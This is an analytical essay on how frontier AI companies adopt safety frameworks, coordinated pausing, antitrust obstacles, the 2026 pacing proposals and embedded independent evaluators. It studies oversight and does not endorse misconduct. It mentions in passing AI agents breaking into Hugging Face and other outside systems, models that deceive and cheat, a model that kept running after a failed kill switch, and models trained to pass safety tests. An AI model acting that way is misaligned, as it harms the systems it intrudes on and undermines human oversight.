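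Four companies published their safety frameworks in the same month because they had a deadline. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, in which 16 companies promised to publish a framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before that summit and described it as in line with the Seoul commitment (Meta, 2025). This timing suggests that Anthropic's example alone was not enough to make Meta publish.

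Even the early cases have more than one explanation. OpenAI links its first framework to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Google DeepMind published its own only days before the Seoul announcement. Anthropic also did not come up with the idea alone, since METR had introduced it earlier in 2023.

Anthropic's example probably had more influence on what the governments asked for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the 16 companies already had detailed policies before Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commitments include much the same things, such as thresholds for intolerable risk and a promise, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if the company can't keep its risks below those thresholds. The governments would have found it harder to get 16 companies to sign if none had already tried such a policy.

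The Seoul promise had no penalty, and many signatories broke it. Four more companies joined after the summit, making 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published frameworks and six had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Of the remaining two, IBM had instead published a summary of existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on people's devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published.

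Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Expected regulation helps explain this, because a company with a legal duty to publish a framework has a reason to do so whatever it thinks of Anthropic's.

### What the frameworks contain

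Documents called safety frameworks can contain very different commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that existed in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updates | 12 |
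| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

Promises to halt are less common than promises to add safeguards, but they did spread to other companies' written frameworks. Only Cohere's framework has no conditions for halting either development or deployment. It also differs most from Anthropic's in subject, covering malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code rather than catastrophes.

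METR counts an element as present even if the company's version of it is weak. For instance, xAI's framework is among the nine with capability thresholds, though it says the company "may utilize" them. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had set specific thresholds in its draft and removed them from the final version. By then, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

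Meta's frontier AI framework has improved. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticized the original version for covering only misuse and neglecting the dangers of AI agents. By mid-2026, Meta had added provisions on loss of control, and the Future of Life Institute gave it some credit for them. This is what a race to the top should look like, although Meta was also preparing for new laws at the time.

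Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. Those provisions were all already public, so any company could have read and adopted them.

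The largest gap was in risk governance, the rules on who makes safety decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best provisions would score 75% in this area, but the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail. Hiring a risk officer costs almost nothing compared with training a model, but it limits what executives can do, which may be why the practice hasn't spread. Assessments of a safety practice should therefore consider how much it restricts executives as well as how much money it takes.

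These scores are limited because they rate what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers also worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Rankings depend on what the assessors look at. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this assessment, while another project, AI Lab Watch, considered evidence beyond the frameworks and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

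### What companies did

An earlier test of voluntary promises began in 2023, when the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and labeling AI-generated media. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

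OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. The eight companies whose models produced sound or images averaged 84% on labeling them, and many used a shared industry standard. But the average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its company scores can't produce a figure that high.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share nonpublic information about risks with the government.

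This pattern fits the view that cheap or profitable practices spread best, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the 16 companies mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, perhaps because the first group already did more of what the White House wanted.

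The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3. The scores use the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and 0 is an F. The table compares them with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
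|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – |

Of the companies at the bottom of the Future of Life Institute's safety ratings, only Meta was catching up, though all of them should be if companies were racing to the top. Among the eight companies rated in both editions, the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19 points, and the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. In existential safety, which covers preparations for the most extreme risks, reviewers gave no company more than a D+ and failed six of the nine.

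Small changes in these scores mean little, because the new edition has two more indicators than the old one and reviewers decide for themselves how to weight the evidence. Axios notes that several reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so they may have safety practices they got no credit for. Mistral also objected that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised at Seoul.

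The reviewers' most worrying finding was that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause alone, and some had made their promises depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had already found several frameworks that measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a rule, a company can release a dangerous model because a rival has already released one like it. One company's lapse can then lower the standard for the others through the same connections that were supposed to spread good practice.

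### Safer on average, unsafe somewhere

There is some evidence that competition has made AI models better behaved. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that companies eager to release new models have a strong incentive to develop better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One AI model uses long, realistic scenarios to try to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse from the model being tested, and another model scores the results. By this measure, misalignment fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI.

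Rinehart doesn't give the figures. He relies partly on Jan Leike, Anthropic's alignment lead, who welcomed Petri as the first alignment metric his team could steadily improve on. Such a metric is useful, but a team that works to improve a score may end up with models that do well mainly on the test. In 2026, models from all three improving companies broke into outside organizations' systems, so better average behavior in 2025 evidently didn't rule out serious failures.

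The exception, xAI, matters as much as the trend because competitive pressure can make most companies safer without ensuring that none acts dangerously. In April 2025, Adler warned against relying on a race to the top and called for minimum safety practices to "lift up the floor". His argument rests on what he calls the adoption problem, the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to use safe enough practices.

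The adoption problem is more serious for some dangers than for others. If only the first company to succeed matters, Mistral's low grade is unimportant unless Mistral might be first. If any developer's system could help someone start a pandemic, the lowest score in the table may be the most important one. It's also possible to worry too much about stragglers, since a company a year behind the frontier may have no dangerous capabilities to guard yet, and safeguards may be cheaper by the time it does.

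Anthropic doesn't claim that a race to the top is sufficient. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one defender of the company's original policy wrote that the theory of change had always depended heavily on turning such policies into regulation. He now thought this extremely unlikely.

### Does a safety-focused company speed up the race?

A company has to be near the frontier for its rivals to care what it does. Critics of Anthropic argue that its getting there does more harm than its good example can undo, because another strong competitor makes all the companies hurry.

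Some of their evidence predates Anthropic. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, early large language models, and several of Anthropic's other founders worked with him. In 2020 some of them published "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as their size, data and computing power increase. Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up quickly and get ahead, so that it would have time to make its models safe before releasing them. But GPT-3 led researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to ask for more resources to build similar models. Their executives mostly hesitated until ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, and then the race began in earnest.

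OpenAI's defenders usually argue that someone else would soon have done the same. Critics reply that no other company was then ready to spend so much on language models, and that Chinese companies began funding very large ones only after ChatGPT. The critics may be right that OpenAI brought the race forward by years, but there is no way to test this.

This history is better evidence against OpenAI's strategy than against Anthropic's. Anthropic held back its first version of Claude in 2022, and the race started anyway, so the case against Anthropic has to rest mainly on what it did afterwards. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought the company had promised not to push AI capabilities forward and had broken that promise. Many employees told him they disagreed.

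Anthropic replies that it is making a calculated bet, described in its constitution for Claude, which assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless. It can also argue that the frameworks, the classifiers and the new transparency laws are benefits it could hardly have achieved from outside, though the dates of the frameworks suggest that governments deserve much of the credit for them. Neither side has a good estimate of how many months earlier powerful AI will arrive because Anthropic exists.

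A small change to the five-company example shows how much depends on a careful company's effect on its rivals. Suppose four companies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding one is 0.9⁴, or 66%. A fifth, more careful company then joins, with a risk of 1%.

| Effect on the four rivals | Every developer adds risk | First to succeed decides |
|---|---|---|
| No fifth company | 66% | 90% |
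| It joins, and rivals stay at 10% | 65% | 92% |
| It joins, and its example cuts them to 8% | 71% | 93% |
| It joins, and competition pushes them to 13% | 57% | 89% |

The last column assumes that every company is equally likely to finish first. If every developer adds risk, the new company does slightly more harm than good unless it makes its rivals safer, though cutting their risk from 10% to about 9.8% is enough to break even. If the first company to succeed determines the outcome, the new company does good just by having a chance to win, and the benefit disappears only when its rivals' risk rises above about 12%. In both cases, its effect on the other four companies can easily outweigh the direct effect of its own conduct. Anthropic's low accident rate, if it has one, is therefore a poor answer to the acceleration objection. A better answer would be evidence that its rivals are safer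 than they would have been without it.

### Will a particular practice spread?

Three questions help predict whether other companies will adopt a practice: who bears the burden, who can see whether a company follows it, and what happens to the last company to adopt it. The answers below are judgments based on the evidence so far.

| Practice | Who bears the cost | Who can see it | What happens to the last adopter | Will it spread without rules? |
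|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing unreliable answers | The company, which recovers it through sales | Customers | It loses customers | Yes |
| Publishing a safety framework | The company, but the cost is small | Everyone | It gets bad publicity | Yes, often with vague promises |
| Filtering requests for help with weapons | The company, and users whose harmless requests it blocks | Outside testers | It attracts attackers but loses few customers | Partly |
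| Giving an independent officer power to stop a release | Executives, who lose control | Mostly insiders | Its executives keep their freedom | Slowly |
| Protecting weights from the most capable states | The company, at very high cost | Almost nobody outside | It saves money until someone steals a model | No |
| Delaying a model for safety | The company and its shareholders | Outsiders, if the company announces it | It gains time and customers | No |

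When a safety practice involves a costly delay, the last company to adopt it has the most reason to hold out, because it can win customers from all the companies that have already slowed down. This differs from a fault that annoys customers, where the last company faces more pressure to fix it once most others have.

The questions also help in designing a practice. Suppose a company gives outside testers a month with every new model before release. Its rivals can see this if the testers publish reports, but each rival saves a month per release by not doing the same, so the practice probably won't spread far. If the testers can work during the final weeks of training, the delay might shrink to a few days. And if banks and hospitals then refuse to buy any model without a published report, the last company to adopt the practice will lose sales by holding out.

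## Agreeing on a common pace across companies

A company rarely copies a rival's delay if doing so would lose it money. If rivals agree to slow down together, each loses some sales, but none falls behind another company that keeps the agreement. Before signing, they have to agree on what slows down, what triggers the slowdown, who checks compliance, what the penalty is for a breach and when the slowdown ends.

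### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed template is Alaga and Schuett's 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*. Its five-step scheme links a joint pause to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models and related research.
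3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models of their own.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that started the pause.

Suppose company A finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and stops the training run. Company B is training a model of about the same size on similar data, so it stops too, even though its own model hasn't failed a safety test. Company C is two years behind, so it carries on. Company D is harder to judge because its model is half the size but uses a newer method. Alaga and Schuett name design, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity, but they leave it to later research to decide how similar two models must be for both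 companies to stop.

Under coordinated pausing, unlike a general moratorium, companies give up nothing until a model fails a test, so they might be more willing to sign. The Future of Life Institute proposed a general moratorium in 2023, in a letter calling on every company to pause its training runs for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no company paused.

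That makes the test very important, and it may not be good enough. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Agreeing on what is sufficient is much harder. Anthropic couldn't tell from its own biology tests whether its models had crossed the company's threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer might also train its models to pass the test, though keeping some questions secret makes that harder.

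Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the companies.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer | One company that ignores the pressure may be enough to cause severe harm |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
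| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every member's models | The auditor | Companies have to trust the auditor with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies can lobby to weaken them |

They thought governments should eventually require pausing, but considered the mutual auditor the most promising version in the meantime. It would apply the same tests to everyone, and the companies wouldn't have to negotiate with one another each time a model failed.

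### Training, internal use or release

A company can slow the training, internal use or public release of new models. Outsiders can see release most easily, and delaying it harms the company least. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public.

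Delaying releases alone would do little about AI that speeds up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz relays this figure in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. At twice the earlier pace, a company that delayed a release by three months but kept working internally would make as much progress in those months as it once made in six.

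The same figures show why a promise to "slow down" needs a baseline. Without one, two companies could both promise to slow down by a quarter and mean quite different things. A company that has doubled its speed has to cut it by half to return to its earlier rate of progress. If the true speedup is a factor of 1.3, a 23% cut is enough, and if it is a factor of 3, the cut has to be 67%.

Alaga and Schuett propose that companies stop training and releasing models, and restrict access to similar models already on the market. They are less sure about stopping research. If research continues, companies may spend the pause finding better methods on small models, then make a sudden leap once they can use all their computing power again. Restricting research avoids this leap, but checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than checking whether a data center is running.

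### Checking, penalties and the end of a pause

Better checking allows smaller penalties. Suppose a company would gain $8 billion by secretly continuing to train during a pause. If an auditor has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty has to be at least $16 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance rises to 80%, $10 billion is enough. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They also suggest that cloud providers cut off computing power to companies that are supposed to be pausing, though this wouldn't stop a company that owns its data centers.

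The auditor must also confirm that the model it tested is the one the company releases. The version of GPT-4 that outside assessors examined before its 2023 launch was not the final one. A company can prove that two copies are the same by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. Even an honest promise to stop can fail for technical reasons. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that on September 20 an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand.

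Ending the pause may cause more trouble than starting it. Companies whose own models haven't failed will want to resume first. A company might also falsely report a failure, either to hold its rivals back if it is ahead or to catch up if it is behind. False reports are harder to make if an independent auditor runs the tests and employees can safely report manipulation.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

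Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If the three bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes scarcer and they can charge more for it. Courts consider this kind of agreement, called an output restriction, so likely to harm customers that they usually treat it as illegal per se, which means they condemn it without hearing the bakers' reasons. An agreement between two AI companies not to release new models for three months has the same form as the bakers' agreement.

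Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it. A company would much rather face this test, because it can defend its reasons for the agreement. But Felstead warns that safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, since the harm it is meant to prevent would be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

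The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because the companies haven't agreed to anything. A contract between them carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. The commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists.

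To reduce their antitrust risk, the companies can make separate promises without discussing them, communicate only through an auditor or regulator, and avoid punishing companies that don't take part. The government could issue guidance on when it would judge a pause by its effects. Congress could create a narrow exemption, or require companies to stop at certain thresholds. Felstead considers a legal requirement the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, but he also thinks it is the least likely to happen soon.

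The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, have opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several responses asked them to protect safety work by AI companies. In late June, Felstead was still urging the agencies to address the issue. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave a discouraging answer in September, when he told AI companies that he was "deeply suspicious" of requests for exemptions when they came from companies that were also lobbying for new regulations.

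Even a favorable answer from both agencies wouldn't remove the legal risk. State attorneys general and customers could still sue, and customers can claim three times their losses. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, so a company with customers in Europe could also face enforcement there.

OpenAI has claimed that the companies need no waiver to cooperate. This is plausible for shared tests, incident-reporting rules and auditor qualifications, none of which limits what anyone can sell, but much less plausible for a common limit on training or release. Amodei has argued that some coordination that would help with pacing is "legally challenging" and needs government support. OpenAI and Amodei may have different kinds of cooperation in mind.

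### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic raised the idea of a joint pause in a June essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The essay appeared a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Felstead quotes the company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Anthropic wanted companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also proposed a standards body for the industry.

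On September 12, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

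He didn't regret opposing a pause in 2023. Models then could barely act on their own, and he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Newer models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those behaviors. He thought alignment research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained even one or two extra years.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

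1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

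Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second step, the common pace, is the vaguest of the three. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work, and that embedded evaluators would make this easier. Such standards could make development safer without slowing it.

Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis also endorsed the call. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman adopted its first step, and Musk didn't mention any policy.

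Musk's one specific proposal was for competing companies to test one another's models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested each other's models in their 2025 pilot, but those models were already public. Having companies scrutinize one another was among the least popular ideas in the 2023 survey of experts, with an average rating of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. People at AI companies rated it 1.2, although the difference from other groups wasn't statistically significant.

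Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies don't need to coordinate because they already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. Meta delayed a Muse model on its own, which is consistent with his position. But a company's own incentives mainly cover harm it would pay for, and the people calling for a common pace were worried about much larger harms.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The second step needs legal help from the US government, and the third needs both the US and Chinese governments.

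### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to start it themselves, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

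The companies had first wanted federal oversight. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

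The working group discussed having the authority support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises. The group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members doubted that it had enough resources.

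None of these duties limits pace. The authority could eventually act as Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, but only if members gave it the power to tell them all to stop. The companies haven't described any enforcement powers.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body, but most brokers that deal with the public have to join, and a federal agency supervises it. Brokers can't escape a fine by resigning and carrying on with their business, whereas an AI company could leave a purely voluntary authority whenever the authority's demands became expensive.

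Possible leaders included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg and two former government technology advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, were candidates for scientific adviser. The working group hadn't approached some of these people. Barnes and Christiano both know the subject well, but each could have a conflict of interest, because METR might need certification from the authority and Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI.

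The group expected the first round of assessments to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, although the standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. It hadn't decided who could join.

In early December 2026, the authority still seemed to be only a plan. One news aggregator had reported its launch, but outlets with better sources had reported only an intention to launch it, and the founding of such an important body would probably have drawn more coverage. A public list of members, a chief executive and a first set of standards would be much better evidence that it had launched.

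### What embedded evaluators can see

The first step of Amodei's plan went further in October, when Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

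Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. Groups at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has the highest level. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic can't block METR's reports and can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can disclose that information was removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

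METR's first large report on Anthropic's research shows how much this access can reveal. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from a jump with the release of Claude Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speedup. They changed their minds after seeing internal evidence that outsiders couldn't have obtained.

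The public saw much less of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. For this report, Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, which is broader than the categories TechCrunch described. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how it reached them.

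For an agreement on pace, this may be enough. A rival that has promised to slow down needs to know whether Anthropic has kept its side of the agreement, not how it trains its models. An evaluator can report compliance in one sentence. Such reports could greatly shorten the monitoring lag, which matters because pacing can collapse if cheating stays hidden for too long. But the rival has to trust the evaluator, and each company would need an evaluator with similar access.

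OpenAI's evaluators have less access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of organizations but noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary pledge from September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. In December, he concluded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was providing the full employee-like access it had promised. He thought this could happen even in a well-meaning company, because protecting trade secrets from evaluators is expensive and annoying.

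Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, who argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said they would inevitably miss things because they would have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own tests. Anthropic compares the researchers to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those inspectors work in larger teams and have decades of experience to draw on. He would treat the researchers' findings as results from a pilot program.

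Embedded evaluators also have no authority to declare that a company has crossed its own threshold. After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a coordinated pause had depended on that threshold, someone would have had to decide whether she was right. There was no such agreement, so no one had to act on her judgment.

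### The months after September

The companies that endorsed a slower pace have continued to release models. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay. According to 9to5Google, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. The table compares what the leaders of five companies said with what their companies had done by early December.

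| Company | Position in September | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for slower growth in capabilities | Launched Opus 5.5; admitted METR; postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January |
| OpenAI | Agreed; Altman told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down | Launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna; paused frontier training for 11 days; canceled GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later |
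| Google DeepMind | Endorsed the call | Announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| xAI | Musk agreed with Amodei but expected research to continue | No known slowdown |
| Meta | Saw no need to coordinate | No known change after its earlier delay of a Muse model |

These releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and companies had probably finished most of the work on the autumn's models before his essay appeared. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed also mostly covers earlier months, so it can't show whether the company has slowed since September.

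But a promise can't reassure a rival if nearly any release schedule would satisfy it. By December, the companies had no common limit, trigger or end date, and only Anthropic had announced a delay explicitly to meet a higher safety standard. Amodei had already turned to legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where his principles include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This suggests he no longer expected voluntary coordination to be enough, if he ever had.

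### Are the large companies forming a cartel?

A common pace could protect the companies that set it from competition. Ferguson warned that requests for an antitrust exemption might look like "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to keep others out. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Washington of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Some people in the industry worry that the planned authority would make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market and for developers of open models to influence the authority's standards.

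Amodei's own argument gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan acceptable to the companies, since none has to give up its position, but an antitrust lawyer could describe it as an agreement to preserve market shares.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, because anyone can keep a copy. Alaga and Schuett want companies to restrict access to models already in use if a similar one fails a test, so they conclude that members of the scheme shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models. A company whose business depends on openness would have to change that business to join.

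Defenders can reply that a pause at the frontier restrains the largest companies first. In the earlier example, company C could keep working because its models were two years behind, and it would gain ground while A and B waited, which a cartel normally tries to prevent. The planned authority's first assessments would also leave out many open developers. The reply is weaker if C stops when it reaches the frontier, because it can then catch up with the leaders but never overtake them. Holding back better models also protects sales of the ones already on the market.

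Whether large companies can use shared rules against smaller competitors depends on what the rules require. Suppose every developer above a certain capability level must pay $20 million for an audit. That would be about 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $60 billion, but half the revenue of one that brings in $40 million. If the large companies also choose the auditors and write the tests, the smaller one has good reason to suspect their motives. A rule would be much harder to misuse in this way if it applied only to the most expensive training runs, ended after six months unless an independent party renewed it, and prohibited any discussion of prices.

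Felstead opposes a general exemption from antitrust law for the same reason. He wants a narrow mechanism for safety, with conditions that prevent companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The companies could also share control of the standards with smaller developers, customers and independent researchers. Government supervision would be a more convincing answer to the charge that they are a cartel, and the three companies had originally asked for it. Zuckerberg and Huang helped block it, which left the companies planning to write their industry's standards by themselves.

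## Turning voluntary commitments into binding rules

A company can leave a voluntary standards body or rewrite its safety policy when the policy becomes expensive, but it can't opt out of a law. Several frontier AI laws began as practices that companies had already adopted. One company shows that a practice is feasible, a legislature writes it into law, an auditor or agency checks compliance, and a penalty makes a breach more expensive than compliance. Without the checks and penalties, the law may change little beyond paperwork.

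### From company policy to law

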